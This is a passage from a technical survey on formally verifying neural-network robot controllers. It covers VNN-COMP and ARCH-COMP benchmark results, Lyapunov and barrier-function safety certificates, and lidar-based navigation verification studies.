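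Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since all three tools ran on GPU machines. But nnenum solved 183 instances within the same limit using only CPUs, so better algorithms must account for much of the improvement.

A property counts as "solved" whether it is shown to hold or shown to be false. Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 are false. Judging by the order of the published run times, 39 of the false ones are cases of property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores when another aircraft is far away and much slower. A network can violate this property and still choose a sensible advisory, because only the best score determines the choice.

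Another six violations concern properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer. All six come from the same three networks, which handle situations where the two aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right answer there, so the properties are probably too strict for those cases.

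With three tools at 100%, ACAS Xu can no longer rank the best verifiers, but it can still separate strong tools from simple ones. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a minimal baseline, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It solved 92 instances, or about half. The other half apparently needs branch and bound or a better search for counterexamples.

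A verifier that gets full marks on ACAS Xu may not do as well on other controllers of similar size. Developers have had the same networks and ten properties since 2017, and they may choose their tool's settings separately for each benchmark. A verifier could do well partly because its developers have spent years on these 186 instances.

ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the regular track, tries to make old problems hard again. It takes instances from ACAS Xu and three older benchmarks and turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is stable and outputs z. The expression

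2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable, because z − 2 lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that treats the two neurons separately now gets looser bounds for exactly the same function. SuperSimple solved only 52 of the 120 ReluSplitter instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, so this did not restore much difficulty at the top.

The extended track has two newer benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, which use features of VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report results for both but do not yet describe their properties. On "isomorphic", α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. The networks are the same small aircraft networks or close variants, yet the leading tools' scores again differ widely. New kinds of property may therefore do more than new networks to make ACAS Xu informative. The other benchmark, "monotonic",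 is much easier, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

### TLL Verify Bench

James Ferlez proposed TLL Verify Bench to compare general verifiers with algorithms built only for two-level lattice (TLL) networks. A TLL network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima.

Simple controllers often have this form. Suppose a robot steers back towards a line with the command −2x, where x is its sideways distance from the line, but its steering cannot go beyond 1 in either direction. The actual command is

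max(min(−2x, 1), −1).

The linear functions are −2x, 1 and −1, and the groups are {−2x, 1} and {−1}. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and a similar formula works for the minimum.

The networks in the benchmark have two inputs, one output, and between 8 and 64 linear functions, which Ferlez generated at random. Each property requires the output to stay above, or below, a random number everywhere in the square [−2, 2]².

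The largest of these networks has 67 million parameters, but that figure is misleading because many of the weights are zero. The zeros come from stacking the separate branches of a TLL network into fully connected layers, which Ferlez did because many verifiers accept only such layers. The networks also have just two inputs, so splitting the input set works very well. Five tools solved all 32 instances in 2026, including SobolBox, which does not prove its results.

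The benchmark shows that a verifier can handle very large weight matrices when the input has few dimensions. It is weaker evidence about robots, because training might produce networks that are easier or harder to verify than random ones, and most robots need more than two inputs.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP included a benchmark of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Its three tasks were CartPole, LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Dubins Rejoin (bringing an aircraft back into formation with another). In the standard version of CartPole, the network receives four numbers and chooses between two actions. In LunarLander, it receives eight numbers and chooses among four actions. The Turtlebot controller has a similar number of inputs and actions, with nine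 and three.

The competition no longer included the benchmark in 2025 or 2026. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe replaces it, because the closest one, cersyve, checks certificates together with the controllers and the equations of motion. A team that trains a small navigation network by reinforcement learning will therefore find no recent VNN-COMP results for similar networks, even though current tools can handle networks of that size.

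### Results in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2344.0 out of a possible 2400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1725.5. α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with 600.0 points to Vibecheck's 574.0.

Vibecheck was a new verifier in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months by directing Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to write the program. It combines techniques that other verifiers already used, such as bound propagation, zonotopes and branch and bound, with a GPU solver that its developers think may be new. The organisers judged none of its answers wrong.

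The next table shows how many instances the four leading tools solved on the benchmarks from the earlier table. The results do not show whether an unsolved instance was a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" answer. The time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Instances | Time limit | α,β-CROWN (proofs + counterexamples) | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 1.9 min | 186 (139 + 47) | 186 | 186 | 183 |
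| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 10 min | 32 (20 + 12) | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| cersyve | 12 | 1.5 min | 12 (6 + 6) | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 0.5 min | 80 (68 + 12) | 80 | 8 | none listed |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 3.5 min | 99 (93 + 6) | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15 min | 60 (59 + 1) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| cGAN | 21 | 17 min | 20 (8 + 12) | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 20 min | 18 (18 + 0) | 16 | 15 | 15 |

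α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100 on each of the seven benchmarks close to robotics. Their whole difference of 65.4 points comes from the other 17. More than half of it comes from a single benchmark on traffic sign recognition, where α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties and Vibecheck to 22. No tool proved any property there. VNN-COMP still has plenty of unsolved problems, then, but few of them are in the benchmarks that resemble robot control.

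LSNC-ReLU and VGGNet16 show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a benchmark is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 500,000 times as many parameters, yet four tools solved at least 15 of its 18 instances. On LSNC-ReLU, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties. PyRAT found eight counterexamples and another tool, NNV, found nine.

The input sets probably explain much of this. Some VGGNet16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel of a photograph, which leaves most neurons stable. An LSNC-ReLU property covers a ring-shaped region whose boundary depends on another function that the verifier must also bound. The other tools may also have lacked support for this kind of input set. The results do not show which explanation matters more.

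These figures come from tools used by their own developers. An engineer who downloads a verifier may do much worse, and Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to estimate what a non-expert could achieve with simple methods. It scored 665.3 points in the regular track, 28% of the winner's total. On LinearizeNN, where nine tools solved every instance, it solved 15 of 60. On cersyve, it found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six true properties. NeuralSAT's results are more encouraging. Its developers say they do not tune it for individual benchmarks, and it solved at least 98% of the instances on five of the seven benchmarks close to robotics.

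### Did verifiers improve between 2025 and 2026?

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, with 1566.9 out of 1600 points. That is 97.9% of the maximum, compared with 97.7% in 2026. These percentages cannot show progress, because each score is relative to the best tool of the same year. If every verifier had become twice as good, the scores could have stayed the same.

Counts of solved instances are more useful, but only for benchmarks used in both years. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, and kept all of the original 16. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances on those 16 in 2025. Its 2026 results on the same benchmarks add up to 2,615, which is 40 more.

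NeuralSAT's results help show whether α,β-CROWN's gain of 40 instances is large. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years, so any difference in its results should come from the competition. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 instances on the 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 2,319 in 2026, a drop of 118. Part of the drop seems to come from stricter checks, since the organisers rejected only five of its answers in 2025 but 94 in 2026. If the listed version is correct, changes in the competition alone can shift a tool's count by about three times α,β-CROWN's gain.

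The instances also change, because VNN-COMP's organizers ask proposers for a program that generates them from a random seed. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular instances. Some benchmarks changed in other ways too. For example, NN4Sys, which contains networks used in databases and video streaming, went from twelve networks to eleven.

Among the benchmarks close to robotics, the one clear change is that LSNC-ReLU moved from the extended track to the regular one. At least half of the teams therefore voted for it, even though most of their tools could not prove any of its properties. On the other benchmarks in this group, the leading tools were at or near 100%, which left little room for a visible gain in 2026. In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year among their ideas for future competitions.

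## Which benchmarks test the network together with the robot's motion?

The main shared benchmarks for closed-loop verification come from AINNCS, a category of the yearly ARCH-COMP competition. In 2026, four verifiers tried its 12 benchmarks, which contain 23 test problems, and together settled all but two. The networks are small, though, and the longest run lasts 40 seconds. Safety certificates avoid the limited horizon by replacing the step-by-step calculation with a condition that must hold at every state. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test this approach.

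### How an AINNCS problem is set up

Each problem describes the plant with differential equations of the form ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the command and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The network reads the state at fixed intervals and computes a command that stays constant until the next reading, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. The problem also specifies a set of initial states, a property to verify and a time horizon.

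In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, for example, one car follows another. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, the rear car drives at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and the front car begins to brake. Every 0.1 seconds, the network outputs a new acceleration for the rear car. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at its initial speed.

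To prove this, a verifier goes through 50 rounds. In each round, it bounds the commands the network can give for the current set of states, then computes where the cars can go in the next 0.1 seconds under any of those commands. The calculation also has to cover the time between readings, because the gap could become too small then.

The competition began in 2019 with three tools and five benchmarks (*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019). By 2024 it had five tools and 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, 2024). The organisers run all tools on the same server but do not rank them. They say the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

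The table describes the 12 benchmarks of 2026 and is based on the report by Sasaki and colleagues. The number of control steps is the horizon divided by the time between commands.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Control steps | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Keep a safe distance |
| TORA (cart on a spring) | 4 | 3 × 20 for two controllers, widths not listed for the third | 10 or 20 | Reach a target region, or stay in a box |
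| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Reach a target region |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft) | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks of 5 × 20 | 10 | Stay 100 feet above or below another aircraft |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Not listed | 20 | Keep the angle in a range after 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Not listed | 20 | Stay in a box |
| Airplane | 12 | Not listed | 20 | Limit sideways drift and tilt |
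| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Avoid an unsafe set |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Reach a target altitude and stay there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal |
| CartPole | 4 | Not listed | 500 | Balance a pole almost perfectly after 8 s |

All the controllers receive exact state variables or simple quantities such as the distance between two cars, and none uses lidar beams or camera images. The unicycle is the only benchmark with a random disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration.

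### Results in 2026

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach compute reachable sets step by step, using the polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models described earlier. The fourth tool, immrax, can treat each state variable's lower and upper bounds as separate variables with their own equations of motion. Simulating this larger system once then gives a box that contains every possible run. This took 0.12 seconds on the cruise control benchmark, compared with 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for the other tools.

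In the next table, "disproved" means the tool found a run that violates the property. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| TORA (3 controllers) | 3 proved | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved |
| Unicycle | Proved | Proved | Proved | – |
| VerticalCAS (8 cases) | 3 proved, 5 disproved | 3 proved, 5 disproved | 2 proved, 2 disproved | – |
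| Single pendulum | Proved | Proved | Proved | Disproved |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 disproved, 1 unknown | 1 proved, 1 disproved | 1 proved, 1 disproved | – |
| Airplane | Disproved | Disproved | Disproved | – |
| Attitude control | Proved | Proved | Proved | Contradictory |
| Quadrotor | Proved | Proved | Smaller initial set only | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Smaller initial set only | – |
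| Navigation (2 controllers) | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved | 1 proved |
| CartPole | Smaller initial set only | Unknown | – | – |

Most of these answers came quickly, and CORA took less than ten seconds on 19 of the 23 problems. But no tool was best on every problem. On the double pendulum controller that meets its property, CROWN-Reach needed 67 seconds and JuliaReach needed 825, while CORA reached no answer. On the quadrotor, CORA was by far the fastest.

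Disproving a property takes little time because one run that violates it is enough. For example, the airplane drifts too far sideways within 0.7 seconds when every uncertain state variable starts at its highest value. But a simulated run is weaker evidence than a counterexample in open-loop verification, because the simulation only approximately solves the differential equations. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a guaranteed enclosure around the violating run.

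In the VerticalCAS benchmark, an aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The networks issue an advisory every second, and the pilot can usually respond with one of three accelerations. The original property requires safety for every possible sequence of responses, of which there can be up to 3^10 = 59,049. The tools checked only the cases where the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together, so a proof for either case does not cover the other sequences.

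Some of the VerticalCAS violations also provide no evidence about the networks, because no controller could avoid them. At 28.5 feet per second, a pilot who pulls up from the start with the strongest allowed acceleration, a third of gravity, is only 93 to 97 feet above the other aircraft after two seconds, but the property requires more than 100 feet. At 25.5 feet per second, the property is also impossible to meet from the lowest starting altitudes.

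### Why immrax gives different verdicts

The competition version of immrax assumes continuous feedback, meaning that the network updates its command at every instant. It does not support sample-and-hold. For the single pendulum, immrax's developers found a run that misses the required range under continuous feedback, while the other three tools proved the property under sample-and-hold. Both results can be right because they concern different systems.

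More frequent updates can make a controller worse. Suppose a robot's distance x from a line changes at a rate equal to the command, ẋ = u, and the controller sets u = −x. If the robot holds each command for one second, it moves by −x and reaches the line after the first second. If the command updates continuously, the robot slows down as it approaches, and 37% of the distance remains after one second. With the stronger command u = −2.5x, continuous updates work better. They leave 8% of the distance after one second, while held commands overshoot to −1.5x and take the robot further from the line each time. A proof for one kind of feedback therefore may not hold for the other. Robot computers normally update commands at intervals, so sample-and-hold is usually the better model.

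For attitude control, immrax's result is unclear. The results table in the report by Sasaki and colleagues marks the property as false, but the text says the developers "were able to verify the benchmark". The report's closing discussion supports the table, naming attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome. The abstract of the previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also supports it, listing the same two benchmarks as the ones where immrax disagreed with the other tools.

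### A worked case: the quadrotor

The quadrotor is the largest system in the competition for which any tool proved the property. Its 12 state variables are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rates of rotation. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each computes three commands, one for thrust and two for turning forces. If the network receives all 12 variables, it has about 9,300 parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the Turtlebot controller.

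The quadrotor can start with each position coordinate anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 metres and each velocity component anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 metres per second. Its angles and rotation rates start at zero. It has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there. The horizon is five seconds, or 50 control steps.

This means a range of altitudes 0.8 metres wide has to shrink to at most 0.12 metres. The real quadrotor does this if its controller works, but the verifier's approximations of the network and the motion add error at every step. The computed set ends up inside the target only if the controller shrinks it faster than these errors widen it.

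CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 3,466 seconds, about 100 times as long, because it first cut the initial set into 1,024 boxes. That averages 3.4 seconds per box, but each box took longer than that because CROWN-Reach processed them in parallel. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CROWN-Reach, which can use a GPU for the network bounds. The competition server's listed specifications include a 64-core processor but no GPU.

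JuliaReach could not prove the property for the original initial set. It succeeded in about ten seconds when each position and velocity varied by only 0.004 instead of 0.4. Each of the six intervals is 100 times narrower, so the volume is 100^6 = 10^12 times smaller. Covering the original set with boxes of this size, at ten seconds each, would take roughly 300,000 years on one machine. This estimate is pessimistic because the JuliaReach team do not claim that 0.004 was the largest value that worked, and CROWN-Reach's split shows that some directions need little or no cutting. Still, with the same network, property and equations of motion, one good tool finished in half a minute, another in an hour and a third not at all. Problem size alone therefore does not show whether a verifier can handle a problem.

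### The two problems nobody has solved

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one under a speed limit. The limit is

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. The equations of motion are linear, and Sasaki and colleagues call the plant and controller comparatively simple, which is why they blame the nonlinear speed limit, the only condition of its kind in the competition.

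A more specific reason may be that some states in the initial set are less than 2% below the speed limit. The spacecraft can start as close as 99 metres away, where the limit is about 0.403 metres per second. Each of its two velocity components can be as large as 0.28, which gives a speed of up to 0.396. If the verifier overestimates the speed for these states by more than 0.007 metres per second, the proof fails before the controller has had much time to slow down.

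JuliaReach's partial result fits this explanation. JuliaReach proved the property in about seven seconds for the full range of positions, but only with starting velocity components of at most 0.14 metres per second. This restriction caps the starting speed at 0.198 metres per second, which is below the limit at any distance, and raises the smallest starting margin from 0.007 to about 0.2.

However, the narrow margin does not explain why CORA's computed set grows uncontrollably. Simulated runs stay within the limit, and no tool found a violation, so the property is probably true. To prove it, a tool would need to control the set's growth and be very precise near the fastest starting states.

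CartPole, by contrast, is difficult because the verifier has to stay precise over hundreds of control steps. The cart can start up to 0.1 metres from the centre and the pole up to 0.1 radians from upright. Between the eighth and tenth second, the cart must be within one millimetre of the centre and the pole within 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees, of upright. The verifier's own errors have to stay below these tolerances, even though an upright pole tends to magnify any error in its angle.

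CORA proved the property only after reducing every starting interval to 40% of its width. With four state variables, this leaves 0.4^4, or 2.6%, of the original volume. The proof took 227 seconds. Covering the original set would require 81 boxes of this size, three along each dimension, and would take about five hours if each box took as long to verify. The other boxes are probably harder, because CORA's box is centred on the balanced position.

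GoTube, a tool described in the 2024 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, takes a statistical approach to such systems. It estimates a tube around the possible runs to a chosen level of confidence, so its answer can be wrong with some probability. In the report, its developers say that it avoids accumulating errors from step to step, and they name CartPole as an example it can handle. GoTube was not among the tools in 2025 or 2026.

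### What the organisers say about the limits

Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks in the competition as "fairly simple". None has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs or six commands. Tools can analyse some much larger networks when the robot's motion is not included. The organisers would like future benchmarks to have larger networks, more complex motion or harder properties.

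Outcomes have also hardly changed. The 2026 edition reused all 12 benchmarks and the same hardware, and the returning tools proved and disproved essentially the same properties as in 2025. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's run time, which fell from 232 to 66 seconds on one TORA controller and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. Some of this gain only reversed a slowdown caused by a new version of the Julia compiler, which was one reason its developers had rewritten their code.

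These problems have no equivalent of VNN-LIB. The organisers share the equations of motion as MATLAB functions and the properties as plain text, so each team has to translate them by hand. This makes it harder to enter new tools, and teams can interpret the same problem differently, as happened with immrax.

### Safety certificates

The longest horizon in AINNCS is 40 seconds, but a warehouse robot may drive for hours. A safety certificate is a function of the state that can guarantee good behaviour for an unlimited time. The verifier only has to check how the function changes over one step, or at one instant, for every state in a region.

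A Lyapunov function V is used to prove stability, meaning that the robot settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it has to satisfy

V(next state) < V(current state)

at every state in the region except the target. V acts as a measure of how far the robot still has to go. Under standard continuity conditions, a robot that starts in a set of the form V < c, where that set is bounded and lies inside the region, stays in the set and converges to the target.

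Over many steps, interval arithmetic gave useless bounds for the robot that steers back to a line, with command u = x and next position x − 0.5u. A certificate, here V(x) = |x|, needs bounds over only one step. If x is between 0.8 and 1, so is the command, and the next position is between 0.3 and 0.6. V is therefore at least 0.8 before the step and at most 0.6 after it. The same calculation works for x between 0.64 and 0.8, and so on, so 21 intervals on each side of the line are enough to get from 1 to below 0.01. The errors do not build up, because each interval is a separate one-step calculation.

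The intervals do not include zero, where both sides of the inequality are equal. A numerical verifier often has to leave out a small region around the target, and the property must be proved there with a separate argument.

A barrier function B is used to prove safety. It is negative at every unsafe state, and the states where B is zero or positive form the certified set. If the robot can never leave this set, it can never become unsafe. For motion in continuous time, a sufficient condition is

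Ḃ(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

at every state in the certified set. Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes as the robot moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the set, B is zero, so the condition says that B must not fall. Further inside, B may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero.

The robot that drives at a wall in the first section provides an example. It has speed v, distance d from the wall, and brakes that slow it by 0.6 metres per second squared. It needs v²/1.2 metres to stop, so a natural barrier function is

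B = d − v²/1.2,

the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Under full braking, d shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so B stays constant and the condition holds. In the earlier example the network kept driving until d = 0.2 with v = 0.6, where B = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The robot had already left the certified set when it began to brake.

An ordinary barrier function proves that a particular controller keeps the robot safe, whereas a control barrier function proves only that at every state some available command would do so. B above is a control barrier function for any robot with these brakes, including one whose network drives it into the wall. An engineer can use B by adding a safety filter, a program that overrides the network's command whenever that command would violate the condition.

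Certificates also have drawbacks. Someone has to find a suitable function, often by training a second neural network, and the condition has to hold over a whole region instead of a small initial set. A failed check is also hard to interpret. If an engineer had chosen B = d − 0.2 for the same robot, the condition would fail at 0.2 metres for any positive speed, because no brake stops a robot instantly. It would fail even if the controller always brakes early enough.

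### Certificates inside an ordinary network

VNN-COMP tools expect a network and a condition on its output. To check a certificate with them, researchers combine the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate in one larger network. This is easy to do by hand for the robot that returns to its line:

1. The first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The command is a − b, which equals x.
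2. The next position is x − 0.5(a − b), which equals 0.5(a − b).
3. The second layer computes c = ReLU(0.5(a − b)) and d = ReLU(−0.5(a − b)), so V(next position) = c + d.
4. The output is c + d − a − b, the change in V over one step.

The verifier now has an ordinary network with four neurons and must check whether the output is negative for every x in a given range. It needs no special support for robots.

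LSNC-ReLU applies this idea to a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The α,β-CROWN team trained the controller and the Lyapunov function V, and replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof therefore applies only to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error. Each of the 80 properties covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, that excludes the target.

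The combined network has only 275 parameters. If a verifier finds a counterexample in one of the rings, the certificate fails there, but the modelled quadrotor may still be stable.

Cersyve covers a wider range of systems. Its networks have up to 4,000 parameters, and each property covers the entire bounded state space instead of a ring. Each network has two outputs, one showing whether the certified set contains only safe states and the other whether the robot stays in the set after a step. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the benchmark proposers' description, which mentions nine control tasks with two networks each, one with only initial training and one trained further to repair violations. That would make 18 networks, but the competition's statistics list 12.

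### Barrier functions in continuous time

Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU compare the certificate's value before and after a step, so ordinary bounds on a network's output are enough. The continuous-time condition is harder to check because it contains Ḃ, which depends on the gradient of B. When B is a neural network, the verifier has to bound the network's gradient as well as its output.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend CROWN-style bounds to do this. They consider motion of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and check the condition

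∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where ∇B(x) is the vector of slopes. The maximum makes this a test for control barrier functions, since one suitable command is enough.

The method first divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex it proceeds as follows:

1. It computes linear bounds on B with ordinary bound propagation.
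2. It bounds the slopes of B. By the chain rule, these are a product of one matrix per layer, and the entries of each matrix depend on x. A product of two varying numbers is not linear, so the method uses a McCormick relaxation. For example, if p ≥ 1 and q ≥ 3, then (p − 1)(q − 3) ≥ 0, which rearranges to the linear bound pq ≥ 3p + q − 3.
3. It replaces f and g with straight-line approximations plus an interval that covers the error.
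4. It combines these into one linear lower bound on the whole condition. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so three evaluations show whether the bound is ever negative.

If the check is inconclusive, the method uses the opposite bounds to look for a definite violation. If it finds none, it cuts the simplex in half along its longest edge and tries again. A GPU can process many simplices at once.

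Vertovec and colleagues compared this method with dReal, a general solver for formulas with nonlinear functions that earlier work on barrier functions had used. They tested both on the same networks, which used tanh activations. On two problems with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, more than 300 times faster than dReal, which took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two other problems, while the new method finished them in 25 and 145 seconds. The second of these used a network with 512 neurons in three layers. All the tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card.

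Network size was not the main factor in these times. The network with 512 neurons needed 9,142 simplices, but a problem with a 128-neuron network needed about three million and took 36 minutes, probably because the robot's motion or a larger number of state variables made the condition harder to bound. The comparison with dReal, which is not a specialised neural network verifier, does not show how the method would perform against the leading VNN-COMP tools.

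Certificates remove the limit on the time horizon, but many varying inputs are still difficult to handle. Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU have at most six state variables. AINNCS has up to 12, but no more than six vary in any initial set. Even the small Turtlebot controller has nine inputs.

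## What do realistic navigation and camera tasks add?

Robots in unfamiliar places rely on laser distance readings or camera images, while most controllers in the shared benchmarks receive exact values of a few state variables. To prove anything about a robot that uses these sensors, a verifier needs a description of every reading or image the sensor could produce. Researchers have proved useful properties of single decisions made by networks that take readings from a few laser beams. Proofs for networks that use camera images so far cover only very small images, simulated scenes or tiny movements.

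### The Turtlebot study in detail

Amir and colleagues trained their Turtlebot controllers for mapless navigation, in which the robot has no map of its surroundings. Each "forward" action moves the robot 5 centimetres, and each turn rotates it by 30°. The researchers used Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, to check six properties of each of the 780 controllers.

Three of them are versions of the collision property from the first section. In one, the front beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres and the other six beams read at least 0.2 metres. The 0.135-metre limit comes from the robot's own body, because the lidar sits at its centre. The other two put the obstacle 30° to the left or right.

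The other three properties concern loops, in which the robot turns on the spot forever. These controllers are deterministic, so a robot that returns to an earlier position and heading will repeat the same actions. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left. In a left or right cycle, it turns a full circle in 12 steps of 30°, all in the same direction.

To find a loop, the verifier has to evaluate the network several times with consistent readings, because obstacles stay in place when the robot turns. Amir and colleagues made this easy by setting the angle between neighbouring beams equal to the turning angle. If the seven readings are l₁ to l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. A full circle involves 12 × 9 = 108 network inputs, but 12 obstacle distances, the target's distance and its starting angle determine all of them.

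| Check | Network evaluations | ReLU neurons in total | Usual solving time | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three collision properties | 1 | 32 | Seconds | 2,126 of 2,340 |
| Alternating loop | 2 | 64 | Minutes | 619 of 780 |
| Left and right cycles | 12 | 384 | A few hours | 293 of 1,560 |

About 450 of the cycle checks (29%) reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, while none of the shorter checks did. A network that takes seconds to check for one step can therefore take hours to check for 12 steps, even with only 14 independent inputs.

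Of the 28 controllers that passed all three collision checks, only two also passed the loop checks. One of these two may drive forward when the obstacle ahead is slightly more than 0.42 metres away. The other never drives forward when the obstacle is closer than 0.88 metres, so it may fail to reach a target near a wall.

Even these two controllers may violate the properties, because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the forbidden action scored higher than the alternatives by a set margin. For the collision checks, that margin was larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best outputs they had measured in sample runs. The count of failures is therefore probably too low.

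The network was also chosen with verification in mind. Earlier Turtlebot controllers had 64 neurons per layer, but networks with 16 had similar accuracy and were faster to verify.

### Lidar studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly gave each hidden layer of their controller only 26 neurons so that POLAR, a verifier based on Taylor models, could handle the network. The controller has 26 inputs, 20 of them lidar distances, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

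For every position along a recorded run, He et al. used POLAR to compute bounds on the speeds that the network could command if each input had an error of up to 0.01. This took 2.5 seconds per position. They then simulated nine combinations of speeds within these bounds and called the position safe if none led to a collision before the next command. Only the speed bounds are proven. He et al. acknowledge that the nine simulated motions are samples and that the result does not prove closed-loop safety.

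They also ran the controller on a Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot, in 500 laboratory trials. By their criterion, 99.2% of the positions were safe, yet 8% of the runs ended in a collision. Both figures can be right because a simulated run had about 90 positions on average, and a single bad position can end a run. Even in the runs that ended in a collision, 91% of positions counted as safe. A check that covers only the next command can easily miss that a robot is heading for a collision.

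In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use a much larger network without having to verify all of it. In one version, a pretrained model with about 256 million parameters summarises an image and a written instruction in 16 numbers. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons then chooses the action from these numbers and 11 lidar distances. Only the small network, which has about 2,000 parameters, needs verification. Its safety rules have to hold for all values of the 16 numbers between −1 and 1, so they hold however badly the large model misreads the image.

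The verification tool, ε-ProVe, searches for regions of the input space in which the small network obeys five rules. One rule forbids driving forward when the three middle rays all read less than 0.2 metres. In the remaining regions, a safety filter called a shield replaces unsafe actions while the robot runs. For the version with the large pretrained model, ε-ProVe certified 91.2% of the input volume in 45 minutes. The certificate is statistical, guaranteeing with 99.99% confidence that the network breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified volume.

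In simulation, the shield removed all collisions but lowered this version's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi and colleagues then tested a related controller on a Stretch, an indoor robot with an arm. It had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and five in 18 (27.8%) without it. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to 15% with the shield.

The certified volume is hard to interpret. Distances range from 0 to 3 metres, so the distances along three given rays are all below 0.2 metres in only (0.2/3)³, or 0.03%, of the volume. The five rules together apply to about 1% of the volume, and any network complies in the other 99%. Since the certified share is below 99%, either it refers only to the regions where a rule applies, or the tool failed to certify much of the space where no rule applies.

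The rules can also miss narrow obstacles. Each rule applies only when at least two neighbouring rays read below 0.2 metres, and at that distance the rays are about 6 centimetres apart. A chair leg 3 centimetres wide can interrupt only one ray, so no rule applies, and a robot with a fully certified network could drive into it.

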